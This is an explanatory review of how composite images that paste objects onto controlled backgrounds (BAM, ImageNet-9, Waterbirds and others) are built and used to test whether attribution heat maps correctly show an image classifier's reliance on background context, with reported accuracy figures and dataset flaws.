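# Object-background composite images for testing whether attribution methods show a classifier's reliance on context

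## What a test with pasted objects and changed backgrounds measures

An attribution method scores each part of an input by its importance to a model's output. For an image classifier, the scores form a heat map over the picture. People use these maps to find out, for instance, whether a model recognises a duck by its plumage or by the water behind it. To test whether the maps show this correctly, a researcher can make composite images by cutting an object out of one photograph and pasting it onto a separately chosen background. The object and background then vary independently, so the researcher can measure how much the classifier uses each.

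*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019) introduces BAM, a large set of images made by pasting objects into photographs of scenes, such as a dog into a bamboo forest. Each image has one label for the object and one for the scene. Yang and Kim trained two networks of the same design on the same images, one to name the object ("dog") and the other to name the scene ("bamboo forest"). The object classifier needs the dog, but the dog doesn't help the scene classifier because dogs appear equally often in every kind of scene. A sound attribution method should therefore give the dog more importance in the object classifier than in the scene classifier. If a method highlights the dog about equally in both, the highlight can't be relied on to show what either network uses.

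The object region is the pixels inside the pasted object's mask, and the background region is all the other pixels. A classifier's reliance on a region is how much its output changes when the region's content is removed or replaced, measured without any attribution map. Context reliance is reliance on the background region. The test measures whether reliance and attribution rank the object and background in the same order. Researchers have made the same comparison with other image sets, including ImageNet-9, which has ordinary photographs with swapped backgrounds, and Waterbirds, which has birds placed on land or water scenes.

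### Class scores and the maps computed from them

A classifier here is a function that takes the pixel values of an image and returns one raw number for each class, called a class score or logit. Logits can take any value, and the class with the highest one is the prediction. In *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) define an attribution method as a function that takes a model, an image and a class, and returns a score for every input value. For colour images, they average the scores of a pixel's colour components. An attribution map shows these scores as a picture, so one photograph has a map for each combination of model, class and method.

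Most of the relevant methods start from the gradient. The plain gradient is the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel, which measures how sensitive the score is to a very small change in that pixel. It can miss important inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) illustrates this with the function f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). The function rises by about 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1, but its slope at x = 1 is only about 0.034, so the input looks nearly irrelevant there even though it produced the whole rise.

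Gradient times input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value, which produces sharper maps. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) note that if black is encoded as zero, a black ball on a white background can never be highlighted, however much the classifier depends on it. Their own method, also called SmoothGrad, adds random noise to many copies of the image and averages the resulting maps.

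Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, needs a reference image, usually an all-black one. For pixel i it computes

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (average of ∂F/∂xᵢ along the straight line from x′ to x),

where x is the image, x′ the reference and F the class score. The pixel scores then add up to the difference between the class score for the image and the class score for the reference. On the function above, with x′ = 0, the method recovers the full 0.993.

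Two other methods change how the computation runs backwards through the network. Guided Backpropagation, from *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), follows the gradient back to the pixels but discards negative values at every rectified linear unit, a common unit that passes on positive numbers and outputs zero otherwise. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) describes layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts with the class score, divides it among the units in the layer below according to their contributions, and repeats this down to the pixels while keeping the total constant.

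*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) computes gradients back only to the last convolutional layer, whose output is a stack of coarse grids that still preserve the layout of the image. It weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that grid, adds the weighted grids and keeps the positive part. The resulting map has the same resolution as the layer, which is 14 by 14 cells in some standard networks.

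TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) produces a score for a concept rather than a map. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) collect example images of a concept, such as stripes, along with random images, and train a linear classifier to separate the two groups by their activations inside the network. The classifier gives a direction that represents stripes. The TCAV score is the share of a class's images, such as zebra images, whose class score rises when the activations move slightly in that direction.

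### Why a map is hard to check

Nobody knows the true importance of each pixel in a natural photograph, which is why it has to be estimated, as Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) remark in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Suppose the object classifier answers "dog" and the map highlights the bamboo. The classifier may be using the bamboo, or the map may be wrong, and inspecting the map more closely will not show which. Sundararajan and colleagues found that no empirical test they could think of separated faults in the model from faults in the attribution method and artefacts of altering the image. They turned to axioms, which are formal properties that any attribution should have. Axioms rule out some methods but do not identify a single correct map, because, as Gevaert and colleagues note, several methods can satisfy the same axioms and still explain the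 same prediction differently.

Many datasets include outlines drawn by people, but these record only where the object is. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) notes that the evidence a model uses depends on the model and may lie outside the outline, so when a classifier relies on the surroundings, an attribution map that correctly shows this scores badly against the outline.

A map's sensible appearance is even weaker evidence that it is correct. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes plausibility, which is agreement with human judgment, from faithfulness, which is agreement with what the model does. Its example is SmoothGrad, whose maps are cleaner than those of the plain gradient. It is unclear why a correct map should be clean, though, and Smilkov and colleagues, who proposed SmoothGrad, allowed that the scattered pixels in the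 plain gradient's maps might reflect something true about the network. Sarpong and Commey report an earlier finding that Guided Backpropagation's maps look much the same after a researcher replaces the network's weights with random values, which erases what the network learned about dogs.

### What deletion tests leave unsettled

A popular check of attribution methods, called deletion, needs no human annotation. The tester ranks the pixels by attribution, overwrites the top ones with a neutral value and watches the class score. A steep fall counts as evidence in favour of the attribution method.

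The edited images look like nothing in the training data, and this alone can lower accuracy. Hooker and colleagues measured the effect on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with a network that classified 76.68% of the clean test images correctly. When they overwrote a random 90% of the pixels, accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed for the task had survived in the remaining tenth of the pixels. Much of the original drop must have come from the images being unfamiliar to the network, but a deletion test would have attributed it to lost evidence.

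The choice of neutral value also affects how attribution methods rank. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, scored more than 15 methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs and found that the ranking changed with the fill-in. For a purely linear model, they proved that overwriting with zeros makes gradient times input and Integrated Gradients optimal, while adding uniform noise favours the plain gradient and SmoothGrad. None of the existing fill-ins they tested both removed the information and left an ordinary-looking image. This included an inpainting model, although *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) lists filling the hole with generated content as a way to keep edited images close to the training data. A fill-in that Picard and colleagues designed around the model itself improved the trade-off.

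Even if part of an image could be erased perfectly, the test would still have a logical problem, which Zhou and colleagues illustrate with an OR function. If a classifier answers "dog" when it detects a head or a tail, overwriting the head doesn't change the answer while the tail is still there, so the head appears useless in the test.

Hooker and colleagues proposed to deal with the strange images by removing the highly scored pixels from both the training and test images, training a new network, and measuring how far its accuracy drops. This brings the test images back in line with the training data but, as they acknowledge, the network under test is no longer the one that the maps described. If the original network used only one cue, the new one may do equally well with another, and the test then rejects a correct map. Gevaert and colleagues add that the shape or position of the overwritten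 patches can itself reveal the class, and they conclude that retraining measures which pixels are informative in the data rather than which pixels a given model uses. Hooker and colleagues reasonably reply that when accuracy drops, the removed pixels very likely did inform the original model, but the result is much harder to interpret when accuracy holds steady.

### Absolute and relative importance

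All of these checks try to measure absolute importance, the exact amount that each pixel or region contributes. Composite images test only relative importance, which is whether one feature matters more than another, or matters more in one model than in another. A tester cannot look up the exact contributions but can control relative importance by choosing how often a feature occurs with each label. In Yang and Kim's simplest example, a grey square is pasted into every training image of every class. The square cannot help to tell the classes apart, so it should matter less than the part of the photograph it covers. The same holds for a dog pasted into every scene, provided that the scenes contain no dogs of their own. A dog is the better test object because a wrongly highlighted dog is far more likely to mislead a human reader than a wrongly highlighted square.

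The test checks only the order of importance scores and doesn't require an unimportant dog to score zero. A method that gave zero to everything would pass a test that required zero, and methods use different scales, so a low score may not mean the same thing for two methods. Checking only the order avoids both problems. It also clearly defines a false positive as an attribution map that ranks a less important region above a more important one.

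Gevaert and colleagues say composites supply "a relative form of ground truth", but they left BAM out of their own benchmark because its scores are tied to one dataset and can't be computed for an arbitrary model and image collection. Yang and Kim concede that success on composites doesn't guarantee success on natural photographs. They argue that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones, which is a reason to take failures seriously and be more cautious about passes.

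Controlling the labels determines which cues are available, but a classifier may ignore an available cue. Zhou and colleagues raise this objection to a set of bird and dog images whose designers had matched the background perfectly to the label and treated the background as the correct answer for any attribution map. A model that Zhou and colleagues trained on those images did well on the background alone, but also on the animal alone. Reliance on a cue therefore has to be measured. Yang and Kim measured it by removing the pasted objects, which reduced their object classifier to guessing but did not hurt their scene classifier. This is also a deletion, so the problems above can affect it too. It has two advantages over deleting highly scored pixels, since the choice of what to remove doesn't depend on an attribution map, and the original scene replaces the object instead of a grey patch.

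Composites allow three comparisons:

- Between models: one image goes to two classifiers, and the object region should get more attribution in the classifier that needs the object.
- Between images: one classifier receives a scene with and without the pasted object. A scene classifier's map should give the dog less attribution than the bamboo it covers. In a variant, Yang and Kim adjust a dog-shaped patch until adding it barely changes any class score, in which case the attribution of that region should barely change either.
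- Against a mask: the tester takes a single map and asks how much of it falls inside a region known to matter. Zhou and colleagues add up the absolute scores in the region and divide by the total for the whole image, which should give a value near 1 if the model uses nothing else.

The mask comparison places the strictest requirement on how the images are built, because the tester must know that the classifier uses the region inside the mask and almost nothing outside it, not just which regions matter more than others. Zhou and colleagues meet this requirement by reassigning the labels at random and then adding a visible mark, such as a watermark, to each image. Only the mark predicts the new label, so a model that reaches high accuracy must be using it.

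## Building the images

To make a composite, a researcher needs an outline of the object, a photograph to paste it onto, and a rule for its size and position. A dataset of composites also needs a rule for how often each object appears on each kind of background, and test images that break the usual pairing. BAM, ImageNet-9 and Waterbirds are all built this way, but from different photographs and with very different pairing rules. Many of their faults come from the cutting and pasting, which leaves traces that a classifier can use.

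### Cutting out the objects

The outline, or mask, marks the pixels that belong to the object. The easiest way to get masks is to use photographs that already have them. Yang and Kim took BAM's objects from MSCOCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with outlined objects. For Waterbirds, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, used the Caltech-UCSD Birds collection (CUB), which has 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with a pixel-level mask for each bird. The same masks can later be used to score heat maps, as *AIM* (2025) does for Waterbirds with the CUB masks.

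ImageNet has no such outlines, but some of its photographs come with a bounding box, a rectangle drawn around the object. To build ImageNet-9, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, ran GrabCut, an algorithm that estimates an object's outline automatically. They kept only photographs with exactly one box, and dropped those where GrabCut failed or where the usual cropping would remove at least half of the box. The remaining masks varied in quality, so they checked the test images by hand and discarded masks that included much of the surroundings or missed the object. They did not do this for the training images.

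A rough mask can include some of the background or miss part of the object. If a dog's mask includes a strip of lawn, the composite still contains some of the old background, which may help a classifier guess "dog". Any attribution the strip receives also counts towards the dog, because the strip lies inside the mask. If the mask misses the dog's ears, they remain in the image that is supposed to show only the background.

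Coarse masks can be drawn by hand fairly quickly. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026), one annotator marked the bird in 287 Waterbirds images, patch by patch, in a little over four hours. These masks were enough to train a detector that separated bird from background in the rest of the training set. Coarse masks are probably good enough for swapping backgrounds during training, but less suitable for deciding whether a narrow band of attribution lies on the bird or beside it.

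An object cut out with an exact mask can still be unrecognisable. *Robust Novelty Detection through Style-Conscious Feature Ranking* (2023) introduces COCOShift, which puts MSCOCO objects onto scene photographs, and reports that many of the cut-outs are hard to recognise without their context. COCOShift therefore includes only composites in which CLIP, a model that matches images with text, could identify the object. This filter favours objects that are recognisable without context, so a classifier may seem less dependent on context on these images than on ordinary photographs.

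### Scenes, sizes and positions

BAM's backgrounds come from ten classes of MiniPlaces, a collection of scene photographs, and include bamboo forests, bedrooms and corn fields. Yang and Kim removed every scene that already contained one of their ten kinds of object. Otherwise, a scene might still contain a dog after they took out the pasted one, and they couldn't compare the same scene with and without a dog. Waterbirds takes its water backgrounds from the ocean and natural lake categories of the larger Places collection, and its land backgrounds from the bamboo forest and broadleaf forest categories.

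Yang and Kim rescaled each object to between a third and a half of the scene image and pasted it at a random location. Many of the resulting images are unrealistic. A bird and a backpack are about the same size, and either may hang in the air above a corn field. The advantage is that an object's size and position are almost no help in predicting its class or the scene's.

ImageNet-9 keeps objects at the size they had in the original photographs. This looks more natural, but size is itself a clue to the class. Xiao and colleagues estimated how strong a clue it is by testing a network on images whose objects had been covered up. The network had been trained on objects against plain black, so it had never seen a background. It got about 23% right, compared with 11% for guessing among nine classes. It had apparently learned the typical size of each kind of object and inferred size from the covered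 area. A network trained on objects with random backgrounds got only about 15% right, perhaps because size is harder to judge in a busy picture.

*ContextShift* (2026) deliberately varies the plausibility of the setting to test object detection, the task of finding and naming the objects in a picture. It generates 131,885 images from 4,952 MSCOCO photographs by changing the geometry or inserting synthetic backgrounds. It also swaps in natural backgrounds along a continuous scale of compatibility with the object, so a tester can see how performance changes as the setting becomes less likely.

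### How often an object appears on each background

The rule for pairing objects with backgrounds determines what a classifier could gain from using the background. BAM pairs each of its ten objects with each of its ten scenes in 1,000 images, for a total of 100,000.

Yang and Kim also made ten smaller sets, each with 10,000 scene-labelled images, that vary in what they call commonality, the share of scene classes whose images all contain a dog. At 10%, only the bamboo forests have dogs, so a dog identifies the scene. At 30%, bamboo forests, bedrooms and corn fields all have them, and a dog narrows ten possible scenes to three. At 100%, every image has a dog, so its presence doesn't help identify the scene. Testers can use the series to check whether a method's attribution to the dog falls gradually as the dog becomes less informative, which is a finer test than comparing the two extremes.

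The Waterbirds dataset has a strong but imperfect link between object and background. Sagawa and colleagues divided the CUB species into waterbirds (seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards) and landbirds (all other species). In the training set, they placed 95% of the waterbirds on water backgrounds and 95% of the landbirds on land backgrounds. The training set has 4,795 images, only 56 of which show waterbirds on land. Given the 95% split, the rest must be roughly 1,060 waterbirds on water, 3,490 landbirds on land and 180 landbirds on water. A classifier that used only the background would be right on about 95% of these images.

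A stricter version, which *AIM* calls Waterbirds-100%, is also in common use. Its training set has no exceptions, so nothing in the data favors the bird over the background as a cue.

Any correlations between objects and backgrounds in ImageNet-9 occur naturally in the photographs. Xiao and colleagues built the dataset by merging narrow ImageNet classes, which would have had too few photographs with bounding boxes, into nine broad ones: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. They grouped the classes with the help of WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy of meaning. "Dog" combines 116 ImageNet classes and "fish" only 16, but each broad class has 5,045 training images and 450 test images. For training stronger networks, Xiao and colleagues also assembled IN-9L, which includes the photographs without boxes and is about four times as large.

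The link between object and background in ImageNet-9 is whatever occurred in the original photographs. Researchers usually train a classifier on these unedited photographs and use the edited ones only for testing, although Xiao and colleagues also made training versions of the edited sets.

*Systematic Generalisation with Group Invariant Predictions* (Ahmed, Bengio and colleagues, 2021) introduced COCO-on-Places, which resembles Waterbirds but has more classes. It puts MSCOCO objects on Places scenes, pairing particular objects with particular scenes during training. According to *OccamNets* (2022), it has nine object classes, with 7,200 training, 900 validation and 900 test images.

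These designs suit different questions. BAM gives the firmest prior knowledge about which region should matter. But in its fully crossed set, the background doesn't help predict the object, so the set doesn't produce the case that worries people most, a network that was meant to learn the object but learned its surroundings instead. Waterbirds is built to produce this case, but both the bird and the background predict the label, so a researcher cannot know beforehand how much a particular network uses either. ImageNet-9 is the closest to ordinary practice but offers the least control, because its backgrounds mix colours, textures and other objects that are associated with each class to an unknown degree.

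*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) criticises Waterbirds for planting only one misleading cue, the background, when real photographs contain several. Its own set of car images, UrbanCars, adds a second object that tends to appear with the car. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, instead extended the Waterbirds method with a stock-photo watermark, which agreed with the label in 90% of the training images, compared with 95% for the background. The first watermark was faint, and a network made only weak use of it on its own, so Alavi made it larger and more opaque until its effect was clearly measurable.

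### Test images that separate object and background

If the test images pair objects with backgrounds in the same way as the training images, a classifier that uses the object and one that uses the background can get the same score. Sagawa and colleagues therefore balanced the Waterbirds test set so that half of each type of bird appears on land and half on water. They also balanced the validation set, which they used to choose training settings. Balancing gives them enough examples of the rare pairings, but they caution that it makes tuning easier than in a typical project, where the validation images would be as skewed as the training images.

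They also kept CUB's official split of 5,994 training and 5,794 test photographs, setting aside a fifth of the training photographs for validation, so no bird photograph is in both the training and test sets. BAM's split is a random 90% to 10% division of the finished composites, which does not in itself prevent the same cut-out or scene from appearing in both parts.

In the standard Waterbirds test set, each bird appears on only one background. The landbirds on water are therefore different birds from the landbirds on land, so some of the difference between the groups could come from the birds rather than the backgrounds. Alavi removed this uncertainty by rendering all 5,794 test birds in every combination of background and watermark.

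COCO-on-Places has three test sets. One keeps the object-scene pairs from training, another uses scenes that never occurred in training, and the last mismatches the pairs by putting objects on scenes that went with different objects in training. A classifier that does badly only on the mismatched pairs has probably been misled by the training pairs. If it does just as badly on the new scenes, the unfamiliar scenery may be enough to explain the errors.

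Besides BAM's original scenes, Yang and Kim prepared the objects on plain grey. ImageNet-9 has the largest collection of edited images, with seven versions that Xiao and colleagues made from the same photographs:

| Version | Object | Background | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only-BG-B | Black rectangle over the bounding box | Original | The background, plus the size and position of the box |
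| Only-BG-T | Box filled with repeated background | Original | The background, without a black hole in it |
| No-FG | Blacked out along the GrabCut outline | Original | The background plus the object's silhouette |
| Only-FG | Original | Black | The object without any scene |
| Mixed-Same | Original | From a random image of the same class | The effect of cutting and pasting while the background still suits the label |
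| Mixed-Rand | Original | From a random image of a random class | The object, with a background that is no help |
| Mixed-Next | Original | From the next class in a fixed order | The object, with a background that always suggests the same wrong class |

Mixed-Rand chooses backgrounds without regard to the label, so about one image in nine gets a background that suits its object by chance. Mixed-Next places each object on a background from the next class, so the background is always wrong. A classifier that relies on backgrounds should therefore do worse on Mixed-Next.

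### Fills, seams and what Mixed-Same controls for

As in deletion tests, the choice of fill matters when an object is removed. The black rectangle in Only-BG-B shows how large the object was. The silhouette in No-FG also shows its shape, and a black shape with fins is still recognisable as a fish. A network trained on IN-9L classified 55.8% of the No-FG images correctly but only 34.0% of the Only-BG-B images. Xiao and colleagues took this difference as a sign that the network had used shape. Part of it may instead come from the strips of background between the object's outline and its bounding box, which No-FG keeps and Only-BG-B blacks out.

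For Only-BG-T, Xiao and colleagues took the largest rectangular strip of background outside the box, repeated it to cover the whole image, and filled the box from the result. The fill has plausible colours and textures but shows repeating patterns and straight edges. They avoided inpainting with a trained model because it might have learned to put insects on flowers, and would then restore the class they had removed.

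Xiao and colleagues excluded images from the background-only sets if a box covered more than 90% of the photograph, because hardly any background was left. In some photographs with two dogs, only one dog has a box, so the other remains after the edit. Xiao and colleagues removed these images by hand from the test set, but not from the training set.

Pasting an object onto a new background leaves a visible seam and often a fringe of the old surroundings. These artifacts matter less for measuring accuracy in BAM and Waterbirds, because the training images are composites too. But if a network was trained on ordinary photographs and its accuracy drops when test objects are placed on random backgrounds, the cause may be the new backgrounds or the artifacts.

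Mixed-Same separates these causes. Its objects are cut and pasted in the same way as those in Mixed-Rand, leaving similar rough edges and stray pixels, but their new backgrounds come from images of the object's own class. Xiao and colleagues define the background gap as accuracy on Mixed-Same minus accuracy on Mixed-Rand, which excludes most of the damage from editing. One network trained on IN-9L lost 6.4 percentage points between the original photographs and Mixed-Same. A direct comparison of the originals with Mixed-Rand would have included this loss in the measured effect of misleading backgrounds.

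The control is good but imperfect, so the gap is an estimate that could be too small or too large. A fringe of the original background surrounds the object in both sets and may help the classifier identify the right class even in Mixed-Rand, which would make the gap too small. The classes are also broad. "Bird" combines 52 ImageNet classes, so a waterbird in Mixed-Same may be placed in a woodland from another bird's image, and part of the 6.4 points could then be a real effect of context. The gap could instead be too large if seams stand out more where the colours of the old and new backgrounds clash.

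An attribution map has no built-in control for pasting artifacts, which Mixed-Same provides when comparing accuracy. A method that responds to sharp edges may highlight the seam around the pasted object, which will look like reliance on the object. Testers can at least compare the maps for Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand images and treat a highlight that stays the same in both as ambiguous, because it may come from the seam as easily as from the object.

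### Wrong labels

Waterbirds has a labelling fault that has carried over into later work. According to Alavi, the original script decided whether a species was a waterbird by searching its name for strings such as "tern". "Western" contains those letters, so the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood-Pewee, both land birds, were labelled waterbirds. A species table in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) marks these two as water species along with the Eastern Towhee, whose name also contains "tern", but correctly marks the Green-tailed Towhee as a land species. All three mislabelled species also appear among the 36 "seabirds" in *Learning Stable Classifiers by Transferring Unstable Features* (2021).

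When Alavi matched whole words instead, 43 species and 21.1% of the photographs counted as waterbirds, compared with about 23% in the original. CUB has about 59 photographs per species, so the three land birds make up roughly one in fifteen of the images labelled as waterbirds.

In the training set, nearly all of these mislabelled birds stand on water. They look like land birds, but their "waterbird" label matches the background, which pushes a network slightly towards relying on the background. In the test set, half of them stand on land. A classifier that correctly recognised a meadowlark there as a land bird would be marked wrong, and the error would count towards waterbirds on land, the group with the fewest training examples. Wrong labels, rather than reliance on context, could account for up to about seven percentage points of error in that group. The actual figure may be lower, because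 a network can memorise the three species as exceptions.

Wrong labels do less harm to a test of attribution maps than to a comparison of accuracies. Reliance is the change in a network's output when a region of the image changes, and a tester can measure this without correct labels. Label errors matter more if the tester uses worst-group accuracy as a stand-in for reliance.

The source datasets contain labeling errors. *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020) uses a corrected version of CUB and leaves out 119 photographs whose true species is not among CUB's 200. In Waterbirds, a wrong species label matters only if it puts a landbird among the waterbirds or the reverse. *Bugs in the Data* (2022) estimates that about 12% of ImageNet's wildlife images are mislabeled. Many of these errors probably don't matter in ImageNet-9, whose classes are broad enough that a beetle labeled as another kind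 of beetle still counts as an insect.

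## Measuring how much a classifier uses the object and the background

A network may ignore a planted cue or use it only partly. Before scoring any attribution map, a tester therefore has to measure the network's reliance on the cue by changing the images.

### Planted cues that a network ignores

In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network to tell two images apart. One had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one near the top left edge, and the other had a round object in the centre and another near the lower right edge. Either object was enough to identify the image, and the network reached 100% accuracy. When they tested it on each object separately, it always classified the edge objects correctly but did no better than chance on the central ones. A benchmark that expected an attribution map to highlight both objects would have penalised a map for leaving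 out the central one, even though the network didn't use it.

The example has only two training images, so it can't show how often this happens. *DECAF* (Lei You, 2026) reports something similar on a larger scale. It added a feature to a large table of data and made that feature's effect on the label reverse when a second feature changed. Among the 135 classifiers trained on this and related tasks, some learned to suppress the feature instead of reversing its effect. *DECAF* concludes that what a model learns may differ from what the task was constructed to induce.

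Zhang and colleagues set a network's weights by hand so that they knew which pixels it used. Tests with composite images instead use a trained network and measure how much it relies on the object and the background.

### BAM: two networks with opposite needs

Yang and Kim's two classifiers are both ResNet-50 networks, a standard 50-layer design, which had already learned from ImageNet before further training on BAM. Each chooses among ten classes, so guessing gives about 10%. Yang and Kim report these accuracies:

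| Network | Object on its scene | Object on plain grey | Scene without the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object classifier | 91.1% | 93.1% | 9.7% |
| Scene classifier | 94.0% | 9.8% | 95.5% |

Each network's accuracy falls to chance level when the part its labels describe is removed, and rises slightly when the other part is removed. The scene classifier probably gains because the pasted object no longer covers some of the scene. The object classifier may gain because an object is easier to recognise against plain grey. If so, the scene does affect the object classifier's output. Its 9.7% accuracy on scenes without an object shows that it doesn't use the scene to guess the object, but a busy scene could still lower the correct class's score.

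Yang and Kim also checked individual images. When they removed the object, the scene classifier became more confident on most of the images it had classified correctly, and its confidence stayed about the same on the rest. They report the share of images with increased confidence as 86.7% in the text but 79.5% in the table. Either figure supports the ordering they need, in which the object matters less to this network than the scene pixels it covers, but this may not hold for every image.

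### ImageNet-9: how much ordinary networks gain from backgrounds

BAM's clean result depends on objects and scenes being unrelated. In ordinary photographs they are related, and the background gap estimates how much a network relies on that relationship. Xiao and colleagues tested networks trained on either all of ImageNet or only IN-9L, the larger ImageNet-9 training set. In the table below, "background only" means the object's box was filled with repeated background.

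| Network and training set | Original | Background only | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 96.2% | 17.8% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 points |
| ResNet-50, IN-9L | 96.3% | 43.6% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 points |
| MobileNet-v3, ImageNet | 91.0% | 15.7% | 69.7% | 56.1% | 13.6 points |
| AlexNet, IN-9L | 86.7% | 41.5% | 76.2% | 54.2% | 22.0 points |

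The two ResNet-50 networks are almost equally accurate on unedited photographs, but the IN-9L network's background gap is more than twice the ImageNet network's. Most of the difference comes from Mixed-Same, where the IN-9L network is 7.6 points more accurate. On random backgrounds it is only 0.7 points less accurate. It seems to benefit more from a suitable background, which fits its much higher accuracy on backgrounds alone. Alternatively, pasting artefacts may harm the ImageNet network more, which would lower its accuracy on both mixed sets. Xiao and colleagues considered whether ImageNet's narrower classes or larger number of images might explain the smaller gap, but a preliminary investigation supported neither explanation.

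They also counted the images that needed their background. For each photograph, they recorded whether a network correctly classified the original, the object on a random background, and the background alone. A network trained on the original ImageNet-9 photographs needed the background for about 35% of the test images, meaning it classified the original correctly but failed when the object was on a random background. This figure has no Mixed-Same correction, so it may overstate the need for context by including any images that the network got wrong because of rough edges.

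In a third measurement, Xiao and colleagues searched for the worst background for each object. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the network answer with the background's class. The most effective insect background made it answer "insect" for 52% of the objects that were not insects. Because the 87.5% comes from a deliberate search, trying more backgrounds could raise it but not lower it. A typical unsuitable background misleads the network far less often, since the ResNet-50 networks are right about three times in four on Mixed-Rand.

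Training on objects with random backgrounds can greatly reduce this reliance. Xiao and colleagues trained one network on such images and another on unmodified photographs. The first network was 17.3 percentage points more accurate than the second on Mixed-Rand, and 22.3 points more accurate on Mixed-Next, where the background always comes from a different class. The first network's accuracy varied by at most 3.8 points across the five test sets that contain the object, but it was less accurate than the second on unmodified photographs.

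Among the ImageNet networks that Xiao and colleagues compared, those with higher ImageNet accuracy were generally also more accurate on backgrounds alone and lost less accuracy when the background was misleading. A network can therefore classify backgrounds well and still follow the object when the two disagree. This is a reason to distinguish between what a network can infer from one part of an image alone and how much accuracy it loses when that part changes.

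Recent models still show a background gap. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) compares three image encoders trained on pictures paired with text. It trains a linear classifier on each encoder's output using the original ImageNet-9 photographs, then tests it on the edited ones. The LeVLJEPA encoder loses the least accuracy, 5.95 points on Mixed-Same and 17.21 on Mixed-Rand. The difference between these losses is the background gap, 11.3 points. The gap is 12.1 points for an encoder trained with InfoNCE and 11.1 for one trained with SigLIP, so LeVLJEPA has no advantage over SigLIP once the damage from pasting is subtracted. All three gaps are within the range that Xiao and colleagues found in 2020. However, the linear classifiers were trained on photographs in which background and label were linked, so some of the reliance on background may come from the classifiers rather than the encoders.

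### Waterbirds: the same data can produce very different reliance

Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds by the standard method of minimising average error. It reached 97.3% average accuracy but only 60.0% worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background it classified least accurately. The average is high despite the weak group because they weight the four groups by their share of the training data. With this weighting, a classifier that used only the background would score about 95%.

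Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) changes the aim of training. It minimises the error of the group with the highest error, which requires the trainer to know each training image's group. This makes less difference than one might expect when a network is large enough to memorise the training set, since a network that gets every image right already has almost no error in any group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore also tried restricting the fit, either with a strong penalty on large weights or by stopping training early:

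| Setting | Ordinary training: average | Ordinary training: worst group | Group DRO: average | Group DRO: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Strong weight penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Early stopping | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |

When ordinary training can't fit every image, it fits the common ones at the expense of the rare ones. With early stopping, the network classified only 7.1% of the worst group's training images correctly, close to the 0% expected from a classifier that uses only the background. Group DRO instead leaves some of the common images misclassified. After a wider search over settings, it reached 91.4% accuracy on the worst group and 93.5% on average.

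Every row has the same images, labels, and planted link between bird and background, but worst-group accuracy ranges from 6.7% to 86.0%. An attribution map that gave most of its importance to the background might be accurate for one of these networks but not another.

The same training method doesn't always produce the same network. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* reports worst-group accuracy of 74.9% for a ResNet-50 after ordinary training, about 15 points above Sagawa and colleagues' figure. A vision transformer, a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches, reached 63.1%, with a spread of 10.4 points over five runs. Average accuracy was 93.6% for the ResNet-50 and 90.1% for the transformer. These averages aren't comparable with the 97.3% above, because they weight every test image equally and half the test images of each type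 of bird have the unusual background. Leaving the 240 unusual pairings out of the training set reduced worst-group accuracy to 33.4% for the ResNet-50 and 21.4% for the transformer.

Worst-group accuracy is an indirect measure of reliance on the background. Accuracy on a group can also be low because the network saw few examples of it, because its birds are hard to identify, or because some of them are mislabelled. Comparing the same type of bird on both backgrounds helps, and testing the bird and the background separately helps more.

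### Showing a network only the bird or only the background

In *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification*, Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues (2025) ran this check on 1,000 Waterbirds test images. Unlike an ordinary classifier, their model divides an image into segments, scores each one for a list of named concepts and adds up the evidence. They kept either the segments the model had selected or everything else, and filled the removed area with the image's average colour.

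| Input | Average | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full image | 84.7% | 97.6% | 70.5% | 77.0% | 98.2% |
| Selected segments only | 84.1% | 88.7% | 78.1% | 84.1% | 89.3% |
| Everything else | 61.3% | 90.6% | 30.3% | 34.5% | 97.3% |

Removing the background lowered accuracy by about nine points for birds on their usual background and raised it by seven or eight for the others. These effects nearly cancelled out, so average accuracy changed by just 0.6 points even though the model was using the background.

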